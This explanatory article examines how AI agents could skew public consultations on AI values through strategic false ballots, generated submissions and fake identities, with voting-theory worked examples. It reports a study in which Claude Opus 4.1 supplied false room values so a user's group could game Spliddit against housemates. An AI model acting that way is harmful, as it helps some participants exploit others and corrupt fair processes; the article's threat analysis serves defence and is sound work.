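# AI agents that compute strategic ballots, mass-produce submissions or stand in for participants when the public is asked what values AI should follow

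## How the public is asked about AI values, and where AI agents enter

Public value aggregation means collecting many people's views on how AI should behave and combining them into one result that guides an AI system. The result can be a list of rules, a training dataset, or an amendment to a company's existing rules. Developers have experimented with it since 2023. They usually argue that a chatbot needs some policy on political argument, explicit content and conspiracy theories, and that a company's staff should not set that policy alone for everyone who uses the chatbot.

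Company staff still mostly decide what values AI should follow. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) uses the term "AI constitution" for documents that describe the values and conduct a company wants from its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation but no democratic process. Developers then use it in training to produce examples for the model to learn from and to score its answers, so a change of wording can affect everything a later model learns. The paper discusses governments that may want to force such changes. The same influence should interest anyone who could get a sentence adopted through a public consultation, and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user) make it much easier to try.

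Public value aggregation has four stages: recruiting participants, collecting their answers, combining them, and using the result. Four cases show how much the practice varies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of over 1,000 people that it used to revise the Model Spec. Anthropic followed in June 2026 with the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a consultation on draft rules for its own models.

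### Recruiting people and collecting ballots

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company supplied the 2023 sample of 1,002 US adults, who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a pool of similar size spread over 19 countries. About a third of the participants were in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

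For Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state. The weighted national figures have a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, and doesn't account for any panel members who misrepresented who they were or any answers that a program filled in.

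Microsoft invited public feedback on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for six weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). It had held focus groups beforehand, but an open call does not select a sample of the public, so the responses come only from people who choose to take part.

A ballot is anything a participant submits to be counted, whether a ranking, a rating, a choice between two AI answers or a written opinion. Clicking "Agree" under the statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" is a ballot. In 2023, participants cast 38,252 such votes on Polis, an online platform where people mark short statements "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers seeded the list with 21 example statements and required everyone to cast 30 votes (fewer if the list was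 shorter) before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

OpenAI's ballots collected more detail. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate replies to each, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made grading criteria and wrote new ones. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset that pairs value-sensitive prompts with criteria written by the crowd. OpenAI reports that in an earlier grant programme it ran, one team gave people voting tokens to spread across many statements, so that each ballot recorded how strongly a person agreed or disagreed. The Anthropic Public Record used familiar survey questions, such as one asking people to pick three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Microsoft asked for written answers. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes some of its questions, including how to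 make "human flourishing" more concrete and where the draft's language is too loose to evaluate.

### Combining the ballots

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns all the submitted answers into one result. Examples include counting votes, averaging, and training a reward model, which is a program that learns from people's choices to score new answers.

The 2023 project used a rule called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted: it squeezes everyone's votes onto a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters. There were two. A statement's score is then the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

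score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the statement would have just missed the effective cut-off of 0.723. With 95% in one group and 40% in the other, a statement scores 0.38, even if the second group is a small minority. The rule is meant to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. It also lets a few extra voters in the smaller group move a score further than they would move a plain vote count.

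The process relied on human judgement as well as the formula. Moderators cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and demands that the training method could not implement, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. Three people then merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. The team reworded each remaining statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

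OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same four replies as the participants. The ranker and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI acknowledges that the results of the first, automated method can change with the underlying model. I would go further and count the model as part of the aggregation rule, so an auditor who cannot rerun it cannot check the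 result.

### What the developers did with the answers

Huang and colleagues trained a test model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and scored equally well in language and mathematics. After this experiment, Anthropic went back to writing the constitution itself. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which the company presents as an account of its own intentions for Claude.

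OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Reviewers weighed risks that participants could not have seen, such as the risk that a permissive rule could allow mass political persuasion. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants. Such review guards against manipulated results, but it also gives a company the discretion to reject genuine ones.

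The link between the public's answers and a model's behavior is hardest to trace in the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic asked about hopes, fears and regulation, not about how Claude should behave. It reported, for example, that 64% of Americans worry about job loss and that 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. It announced no change to Claude, but pointed to policy frameworks it had recently published, which it called relevant to the findings. On a strict reading, this is opinion research rather than public value aggregation.

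Microsoft has more definite plans for the results of its consultation. Help Net Security reports that current models have not been trained on the draft and that a revised code, due later in 2026, will guide development from 2027. Microsoft also plans to publish what it learned from the feedback, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Researchers can also publish people's preferences as data without turning them into rules, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries.

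The exercises with the most direct influence on a model's behaviour had about 1,000 participants each, while the Anthropic Public Record had 52,000 and no evident influence. An attacker could skew the smaller exercises more easily, because ten invented people would make up about 1% of a sample of 1,000 but only about 0.02% of the Public Record.

### False answers and extra people

In a simple example, five people rate, from 0 to 10, how freely a chatbot should offer opinions on politics. Their real views are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The aggregation rule takes the average, which is 5. If the person whose real view is 6 submits 10 instead, the average rises to 5.8, much closer to what that person wants. The 10 is a misreport, a ballot that differs from the participant's real view and is meant to produce a result the participant prefers.

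If the median, or middle rating, is used instead of the average, honest ratings again give a result of 5. The person at 6 now gains nothing by submitting 10, because the middle rating stays at 5, and submitting a rating below 5 would only move the result further from 6. The other four can't gain by misreporting either. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, and the median is strategyproof here as long as each person wants only to bring the result as close as possible to their own honest rating.

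The median's strategyproofness protects against people who lie about their views, but not against one person posing as several. Suppose the person at 9 signs up two more participants who do not exist, and has both submit 9. The ratings are now 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 5 to 6. The two added participants are fake identities (also called sybils), which are invented or borrowed so that one organiser counts more than once.

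### Three assumptions that AI agents weaken

A threat model lists who might distort a result, what they can do, what resources they need and how the distortion could be detected. Consultations have mostly relied on an unwritten one, and much of their protection has depended on three assumptions: that few people can work out how to misreport their views to their advantage, that plausible text takes effort to write, and that each voice belongs to one person. The safeguards used in 2023 reflect these assumptions. A 30-vote minimum and a moderator who deletes nonsense protect well against bored or careless participants but offer little protection against a competent organiser.

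It used to be hard for participants to work out when misreporting their views would help them. In 2023, statements competed for a place among 95 ideas. A participant who liked two statements, one much more than the other, could have helped the favourite by clicking "Disagree" on its rival if the favourite sat just below the cutoff and the rival just above it. But the participant would have had to predict both the cutoff and the opinion group to which the clustering would assign someone who voted that way, and hardly anyone would bother. A strategic adviser, meaning an AI agent that works out the most useful misreport for the person it serves, could simulate the whole count if it had a fair idea of how other people vote. It could get that idea from published data. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code that processed them, and OpenAI released its dataset too. I think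 this openness is worth keeping because it lets outsiders check the result, but it also helps an adviser predict how people will vote in the next round.

The effort of writing was another protection, and probably a more important one. A hundred separate, well-argued comments used to be decent evidence that a hundred people cared, or at least that someone had a large budget. With generated submissions (ballots or comments that an AI system produces, whether or not a real person approved them), one campaigner can produce a hundred comments in minutes, each with its own wording and reasons. How much this matters depends on what the consultation's organisers count. On Polis, a new statement gains no support until other people vote for it, so a flood of statements would mainly waste participants' attention. In Microsoft's consultation, the text itself counts as the vote. The written explanations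 in OpenAI's survey fall between the two, since a model read them for support or opposition to a proposed rule.

The match between responses and real people was never perfect, and organised campaigns were submitting comments under borrowed names before today's chatbots existed. AI agents can now also maintain many fake identities through a long questionnaire, with consistent answers for each. Even without fraud, a response may not come directly from a person. An AI delegate may take part for a real person who has agreed to it, or organisers may use simulated participants, which are AI personas treated as members of the public but not based on any particular person.

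### Telling honest help from manipulation

Whether a participant used AI turns out to be a poor test. These questions separate the cases better.

| Case | Is there a real person? | Did that person agree? | Is the ballot truthful? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system translates or tidies a participant's own view, and the participant approves it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Honest help |
| Members of a group each sign a supplied text they believe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate, but not independent |
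| An AI delegate answers for someone | Yes | Yes | If it has the person right | Depends on its accuracy |
| A participant submits a strategic adviser's misreport | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation by a genuine participant |
| An organiser files comments under strangers' names | Yes | No | Unknown | Fake identity, borrowed |
| An organiser invents participants | No | Nobody to ask | No view to report | Fake identity, invented |
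| A public body counts simulated participants and says so | No | Nobody to ask | No view to report | Open, but not public input |

A generated submission can appear in any of these rows, so software that flags AI-written text would catch a participant who used AI to improve their English as well as an organiser who submitted a hundred fakes. Rewording is harmless in itself, and the moderators in 2023 reworded "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users."

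An organiser can find out, at some expense, whether a participant exists and agreed to take part, but cannot directly check whether the answers are truthful, because only the participant knows their real view. That view may also change. Many of the teams in OpenAI's grant programme found that public opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next, so someone who gives two different answers a week apart may have been honest both times. Because identity checks will not catch a misreport, the organiser's main protection is to choose an aggregation rule under which participants gain little by misreporting.

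## Calculating what one false ballot can gain

No aggregation rule can remove that gain completely if it has to pick one winner from three or more options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the exact conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: the rule always returns a single winner, there are at least three options, and voters may hold any ranking of them. Such a rule must be at least one of the following:

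- dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's first choice always wins
- imposing, meaning that at least one option can never win, whatever people submit
- manipulable, meaning that for some combination of real preferences, some voter does better with a misreport.

An organiser of a public consultation will hardly accept either of the first two, so the rule will be manipulable.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. It also doesn't apply to the median of the five chatbot ratings, because people who want a result close to their own rating can't hold every possible ranking (someone whose rating is 2 can't prefer 9 to 5). Adding chance doesn't help much, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule with a random element can only be a lottery over rules in which either a single ballot decides or only two options can win. An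 organiser could draw one participant's ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but few people would call the result a public view.

Consultations on AI values often collect scores or "Agree" votes instead of rankings. Gibbard's original theorem still applies, because it covers ballots of any form. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single participant can dictate the outcome, someone's best ballot will sometimes depend on what other people submit.

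None of this shows how often a misreport benefits the voter or how hard a beneficial one is to find. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that a rule can be manipulable and still resist manipulation fairly well, because the opportunities are rare, hard to recognise, or both. An organiser therefore needs to know how large the problem is, and the easiest case to start with is a strategic adviser that has complete information.

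### Trying every ballot

Suppose the adviser knows the rule, how it breaks ties, and every other ballot. It can then find the best misreport without any cleverness. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, write the procedure out as an algorithm, which they use to mark the answers of language models:

1. Compute the winner if the user votes honestly.
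2. Go through every ballot the user could submit, and compute the winner for each.
3. Compare each winner with the honest one, using the user's real ranking.
4. Keep the ballot with the best winner, or the honest ballot if nothing beats it.

This search tests every possible misreport, so it finds a profitable one if any exists. The computation it needs depends on the number of options, because m options have m! possible rankings: 24 for four options, 120 for five, about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty.

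In a small example, five people rank four draft rules for a chatbot, A, B, C and D. The organiser uses the Borda count, which gives 3 points to the first option on each ballot, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Four of the ballots are B A C D, B A D C, A B C D and C B A D. The fifth person's real order is A B C D. If that person votes honestly, B wins with 12 points to A's 11.

The fifth person's adviser tries all 24 ballots. Eighteen of them elect B and four leave A and B tied. The other two, A C D B and A D C B, make A win by 11 points to 10. Both move B, the voter's true second choice, to last place, while A keeps the full 3 points it already had.

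For many voting rules, the adviser doesn't need to try every possible ballot. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a shortcut that works for the Borda count and several other scoring methods. The adviser puts the option the voter wants to elect in first place, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without stopping the first from winning. In the example, A goes first and reaches 11 points. B can't go second because it would have 12, but C can. B can't go third either, because it would tie with A at 11, so D goes third and B last, giving A C D B. With twenty options, the shortcut needs at most 400 such checks for each option the voter might try to elect.

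Real consultations can have far more possible ballots. In the 2023 Polis exercise, someone who marked all 275 statements "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass" had 3^275 possible ballots, a number with 132 digits. A strategic adviser could keep the honest answers to most statements and vary only the answers to the ten nearest the cut-off, which leaves 59,049 ballots to check. A computer could easily rerun the count for each one.

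### When the other voters take advice too

The fifth voter's gain depends on everyone else voting honestly. Suppose the others also have advisers and can see that A is now about to win. The first voter's adviser finds that B C D A would put B back in front. The second voter's adviser, working separately, finds that B D C A would do the same. Either ballot alone would be enough, but both voters follow the advice. The fourth voter, whose favourite is C, then has a chance to make C win and submits C A D B.

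| Ballots so far | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Fifth voter switches to A C D B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | A |
| First voter switches to B C D A | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
| Second voter switches to B D C A | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Fourth voter switches to C A D B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 | C |

C wins, although four of the five people prefer A to C and four prefer B to C. Each adviser answered correctly for the ballots it could see. The harm came from two of them using C as filler to push A down.

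If voting stayed open, the third voter, who has voted honestly so far, could switch to B A D C and put B back in the lead with 9 points to C's 8. The outcome therefore depends partly on who votes last, which is a poor basis for choosing a chatbot's rules.

In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) describe a similar case in an invented country with 209 voters and three options. Almost everyone supports one of two leading options, and all of those voters rank the rival leader last. The third option wins, although it is the real favourite of only seven people.

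The ballots also mislead anyone who reads them as a record of opinion. None of the five chatbot voters ranks A or B last in their real rankings, but in the final ballots two put A last and two put B last. An analyst would see two strongly opposed groups, when the voters actually found both options broadly acceptable and disagreed mildly about which was better. If a developer publishes the ballots as data, or sorts participants into opinion groups before counting, this false picture may do more damage than the wrong winner.

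### Hard calculations as a defence

Since the theorem rules out a fully strategyproof rule, Bartholdi and colleagues instead proposed choosing a rule under which finding a misreport that helps the voter takes too much computing. They compared this to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended reader to decode and hard for everyone else.

Their example was a rule called second-order Copeland. The ordinary Copeland method holds a majority contest between every pair of options and scores each option by its wins. The second-order version breaks ties in favor of the option whose defeated opponents have the highest total score, much as chess federations do. The greedy shortcut fails here because moving an option up your ballot may help it win a contest, which also raises the tie-break score of every option that had beaten it.

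In 1989, Bartholdi and colleagues constructed elections in which several pairwise contests are exactly tied and the last voter's ballot settles each of them. With k tied contests there are 2^k ways to settle them, about a million for 20 contests and about 10^30 for 100. Choosing the right combination is equivalent to solving an NP-complete logic puzzle, a kind for which no known method solves every case quickly. In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that manipulating the single transferable vote is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving those puzzles. This voting method repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to their next choice. With one winner, it is also called instant-runoff voting and is used in public elections.

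These worst-case results prove that some elections are hard to manipulate, but they don't show that typical ones are. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that real elections might be small enough for brute force to work, that people's preferences might have a structure that makes misreports easy to spot, and that good rules of thumb would weaken the practical value of their idea. Later research largely confirmed these concerns.

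The simplest problem is that there may be few options. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that when the number of options is small and fixed, a single voter can try every ballot under any rule, including second-order Copeland as well as Borda. OpenAI's participants ranked four replies to each prompt, so the barrier would not have protected a rule that chose a winner from those rankings.

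Even with many options, the hard cases seem to be rare. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, generated elections with either random or similar ballots, under the single transferable vote and a simpler rule in which each voter vetoes one option. In almost every one of many millions of elections, a program quickly found a misreport or proved that none existed. Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports the same pattern with votes sampled from real elections. The best published method for the single transferable vote needs, at worst, a number of steps that grows as 1.62^m, where m is the number of options. For twenty options, that is about 15,500 steps multiplied by the number of voters, while there are 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings. Conitzer and Walsh note that the method often worked quickly even with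 hundreds of options.

Other researchers looked for general reasons. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed in 2007 that a greedy method usually succeeds for scoring rules such as Borda on a specially designed family of random elections. They argued informally that it should also succeed in many other plausible electorates, but critics doubted how widely that argument applies. Simulations by Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006 suggested that a group able to change the result at all can usually elect only two different options. In that case, the group can find one of them by trying any set of ballots, then test each remaining option by ranking it first and the known winner last. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this finds both options if the voting rule satisfies a mild condition.

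Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give a third reason to doubt the barrier. The original theorem shows that a profitable misreport exists somewhere, and these versions put a minimum on the probability of hitting one at random. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers the probability that a voter gains when all ballots are random and that voter's ballot is replaced with another random one. If the rule treats the three options alike, the sum of this probability over all voters is at least a constant times ε², where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship or from having only two possible winners. An adviser could therefore sometimes find a profitable misreport by guessing.

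Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the approach to four or more options. For n voters and q options, the probability that a random set of ballots is manipulable is at least

ε² / (10⁴ × n³ × q³⁰)

They concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". In *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), Mossel and Rácz dropped the requirement that the rule treat all options alike, but the resulting bound was much smaller.

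These bounds are of little use to an organiser as forecasts. With 1,000 voters, four options and ε = 0.1, the formula above guarantees a probability of only about 1 in 10^33. The true figure for a familiar rule may be enormously higher, but the theorem doesn't show whether it is. Its value is theoretical, in showing that no reasonable rule makes opportunities vanish exponentially fast as the electorate grows. The proofs also assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is never true of real opinions. Friedgut and colleagues add that only a few voters might have any opportunities. Walsh's experiments are better evidence for practical purposes.

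Supporters of the barrier reasonably replied that worst-case study has to come first, because there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it is always easy (*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, 2008). The paper also argues that software agents have neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. That argument is weaker now, because an AI agent can write a search program, run it and try a different method if the first is too slow.

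Computational complexity therefore does little to prevent strategic voting in consultations on AI values. An adviser would have more trouble where the count takes a lot of computation or is unpredictable. If a reasoning model turns the ballots into draft rules, as in OpenAI's first method, the adviser has to run that model to test each trial ballot, and two runs may differ. These obstacles also hinder auditors.

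### Coalitions

A coalition is a group that plans its ballots together, and much of the research since 1989 concerns coalitions because one voter rarely changes the result. Coordination can make the calculation harder in theory: under Borda, the greedy shortcut finds the best ballot for one misreporter, but the problem is NP-hard for two. This matters little in practice, because Conitzer and Walsh describe a method that needs at most one more member than a perfect plan would. The method builds the coalition's ballots one at a time, always ranking the remaining options in reverse order of their current scores.

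With few options, a coalition can also test every combination of ballots it could submit. Ten people ranking four options can submit 24^10 combinations, about 63 trillion. But if all ballots count equally, it doesn't matter which member submits which ballot, so there are only about 93 million different sets to test, which a computer can do.

Conitzer and Walsh report how large a coalition must be to change the result under most familiar voting rules, given certain assumptions about how votes are distributed. As the electorate grows, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result, and a much larger one almost always can. This is because chance alone produces a lead of roughly that size when people's views are independent and no option is clearly ahead. The square root is about 32 for 1,000 participants and about 228 for the 52,000 in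 the Anthropic Public Record, though these figures are only orders of magnitude. If the public clearly prefers one option, that option's lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, and 32 people in 1,000 won't overturn a lead of 200 votes.

Borda is vulnerable even to some fairly clear majorities. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) gives an exact threshold for a large electorate in which a share θ of voters hold the same ranking and the rest have random ones. The result is safe from coalitions if

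θ > (m − 2) / (m + 1)

and open to them if θ is smaller. With four options the threshold is 0.4, and with ten it is about 0.73. Just below the four-option threshold, about 30% of voters prefer the runner-up to the leader. If they all rank the runner-up first and the leader last, the runner-up wins, although 70% of voters prefer the leader. Rules differ a good deal in this respect. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, notes that instant-runoff voting has consistently resisted coalitions better than other classical rules.

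The five-voter example shows how coordination can help voters who want the same outcome. The first two voters both wanted B, and their separate advisers told both to misreport. A single adviser serving both would have told only one of them to misreport. B would still have beaten A, by 10 points to 9, and no ballot from the fourth voter could have elected C.

A popular adviser could make the opposite mistake by giving thousands of users the same advice without checking how many will follow it. Conitzer and Walsh describe research on "safe" strategic votes, which never leave a group worse off, however many of its members cast them. Fast methods for finding these votes exist for Borda and some other rules, so a careful developer could avoid the worst accidents within one group. The methods don't account for what a rival group's adviser does.

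### Guessing the other ballots

The analysis so far assumes that the adviser knows the other ballots. Conitzer and Walsh call this "at best a rough approximation of the truth". Bartholdi and colleagues defended the assumption as a cautious one for anyone trying to protect a vote. It suits a threat assessment for the same reason, since it shows the most a single misreporter could gain.

The fifth voter in the example did worse by misreporting because the adviser wrongly assumed that the other four would vote honestly. The adviser recommended the ballot A C D B, and C, the voter's third choice, won. Given the ballots the others actually cast, an honest A B C D would have elected B, the voter's second choice, with 10 points to 8 each for A and C.

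An adviser without the ballots has to work with probabilities. It could draw 1,000 plausible electorates from earlier data, test all 24 rankings in each and recommend the one with the best average result. A computer can easily do the 24,000 Borda counts this requires, so the quality of the advice depends almost entirely on the data. A dataset from last year's consultation shows roughly who believes what, but it may not show which two options will be close this time. Running totals published while voting is open are much more useful to an adviser, and an organiser loses little by withholding them until voting ends.

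Uncertainty can also restore some of the computational difficulty of manipulation. Conitzer and Sandholm show that, under weak assumptions, a rule that is hard for a coalition with unequal voting weights to manipulate is also hard for a single voter who has only probabilities for the other ballots. But this is another worst-case result, and an adviser that samples electorates needs only a good estimate. How well current AI agents make such estimates has to be tested. Holliday and colleagues trained small neural networks to manipulate with partial information, and the networks' success varied widely from rule to rule.

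### What an AI adviser changes

More than twenty years ago, Conitzer and Sandholm foresaw that an expert would need to design a voting algorithm only once, and that anyone could then copy it to any number of agents, including those serving people who know nothing about voting rules. Faliszewski and Procaccia add that software can analyse an election in full, however tedious the work, and is not restrained by a moral duty to answer honestly. If only some participants have such software, the others cast less effective ballots without knowing it.

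However, an adviser can't make one ballot decisive. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the share of random elections that any single voter can manipulate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Increasing the number of voters from 100 to 10,000 would cut that share roughly tenfold. The chance is far smaller when one option has a clear lead. Holliday and colleagues conclude that rational misreporting by one person is mostly a concern for committees and boards.

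Whether a false ballot is worthwhile also depends on how much time or money it takes to work out. Suppose a participant would pay $100 to have a chatbot follow one draft rule instead of another, and a misreport has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding between them. On average, the misreport is worth two cents. Few people would spend an evening calculating a false ballot for that, and the low return has probably kept more ballots honest than the computational difficulty of manipulation has. An agent already working for the user might do the calculation for less than two cents, so misreports could become common even in consultations where each one is worth almost nothing.

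Many such misreports can still affect the result together, particularly if they all push the same option down. In a consultation with 1,000 participants and a close result, the square-root scale is about 32 ballots, so an adviser that coordinates 50 like-minded users would exceed it. The organiser would see 50 real people, each with a valid and slightly different ballot.

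## Testing whether AI agents find profitable false ballots

Few researchers have tested whether AI systems can find false ballots that get a voter a better result than an honest one, especially when the systems can't see all the other ballots. The largest experiment used small neural networks rather than chatbots, and a benchmark built for language models has no results from them yet.

### Small networks with partial information

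Holliday and colleagues trained over 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast one voter's ballot while everyone else voted honestly. The elections had 5 to 21 voters, 3 to 6 options and one of eight voting methods. Each network received its voter's valuation of every option and one of six kinds of information about the electorate. This could be the option that would win if everyone voted honestly, the number of first places for each option, the order of the options by first places, or the winner of each head-to-head contest, with or without details of the margins. The network then output a ranking, which could be the honest one.

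The researchers measured the gain from a false ballot as a share of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least-liked options. Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. A false ballot that makes A win instead of B gains 4 out of a possible 10, or 0.4. Most ballots change nothing, so the averages are far smaller. Holliday and colleagues present the averages as charts, without exact figures for each method, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. For six options and 10 or 11 voters, the chart's scale stops at 0.09 even for an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

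| Method | How it picks a winner | What the networks gained |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Points for each place on the ballot | High gains, even for fairly small networks |
| Plurality | Most first places | High gains, and the order of first-place totals was enough information |
| Black's | The option that beats every other head to head, or the Borda winner if there is none | Shares much of Borda's weakness |
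| Nanson | Repeatedly drops options with below-average Borda scores | Some gain, although manipulating it is NP-hard in theory |
| Stable Voting | A refinement of Split Cycle that leaves fewer ties | Almost nothing with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Instant-runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | Little from most kinds of information |
| Minimax | The option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Among the lowest gains |
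| Split Cycle | Where majorities form a loop, ignores the narrowest defeat | Among the lowest gains |

These results come mainly from elections with random preferences. In a more realistic model, where voters and options are points on a map and voters prefer nearby options, even the best networks gained nothing under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

The paper says little about why Borda was so much easier to exploit than instant-runoff voting, but simple arithmetic explains a good deal of it. With n voters and m options, an option's Borda score follows from its head-to-head margins:

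Borda score = (sum of its margins + n × (m − 1)) / 2

In the earlier chatbot example, with five voters and four options, B beat A by 1 vote, C by 3 and D by 5. These margins add up to 9, so B's honest score is (9 + 15) / 2 = 12. A voter who knows the margins can therefore work out every option's total, subtract the points from their own honest ballot and calculate the result of casting any other ballot. Lowering a rival by one place always reduces its score by one point.

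Instant-runoff voting is less predictable. The result depends on the order of elimination, which neither the margins nor the first-round totals fully determine, and lowering a rival on your ballot has no effect until the options above it have been eliminated. An ideal manipulator could still gain more under instant-runoff than under some other methods, but the networks could rarely find the ballots that would produce those gains.

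In the one exception, networks given only the winner of an honest instant-runoff vote achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. A live display of the current leader would give an adviser nearly the same information.

An AI agent might succeed where the networks failed, because it could sample plausible electorates and count the votes in each instead of turning its inputs straight into a ballot. But one false ballot would gain far less in a consultation of 1,000 people than in these small elections.

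### Asking a chatbot to game a rent division

Specialists had to train the networks. In *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) acted more like ordinary users and asked Claude Opus 4.1 in plain English for help exploiting Spliddit, a website that divides rent. Housemates report what each room is worth to them, and an algorithm assigns the rooms and sets prices so that nobody would rather have someone else's room at its price. That guarantee depends on honest reports. Spliddit's designers knew that people could misreport, but expected few to understand the algorithm well enough to try.

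The user described five people, five rooms and a total rent of $36. The user was person A, could cooperate with B and C, and wanted to keep D and E out of the three best rooms. The user knew little about Spliddit, so asked for a simple explanation. Claude explained the algorithm and supplied false values for the group to enter.

The paper gives the rooms and rents for honest reporting and four scenarios. Each figure in brackets below is the person's honest value for the room minus the rent.

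| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | Room 5, $4.20 (+0.80) | Room 4, $5.20 (+0.80) | Room 2, $9.20 (+0.80) | Room 1, $9.20 (+0.80) | Room 3, $8.20 (+0.80) |
| 1. A, B and C shut out D and E | Room 1, $9.20 (+0.80) | Room 2, $9.20 (−0.20) | Room 3, $9.20 (−1.20) | Room 4, $5.20 (+0.80) | Room 5, $3.20 (+0.80) |
| 2. D and E fight back | Room 4, $3.60 (+1.40) | Room 2, $9.60 (−0.60) | Room 5, $3.60 (+0.40) | Room 1, $9.60 (+0.40) | Room 3, $9.60 (−0.60) |
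| 3. The others subsidise E | Room 2, $7.00 (+1.00) | Room 3, $7.00 (0.00) | Room 5, $7.00 (−3.00) | Room 4, $8.00 (−2.00) | Room 1, $7.00 (+3.00) |
| 4. D and E try to cut their rent | Room 3, $6.00 (+2.00) | Room 1, $8.00 (+2.00) | Room 2, $8.00 (+2.00) | Room 4, $7.00 (−1.00) | Room 5, $7.00 (−3.00) |

In the first scenario, Claude achieves the user's stated goal, and the group gets the three best rooms. But this doesn't serve the group's interests, because A gains nothing and B and C end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. The people who were supposed to lose out lose nothing, since their worse rooms are correspondingly cheaper.

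In the second scenario, D and E defend themselves by each reporting a value of 12 for two good rooms. They win back the rooms they had under honest reporting, so the exclusion fails, but D now pays $9.60 instead of $9.20 and E pays $9.60 instead of $8.20. Verma and Unnikrishnan write that the coalition adapted to the counter-attack, although the values they list for A, B and C are the same as before.

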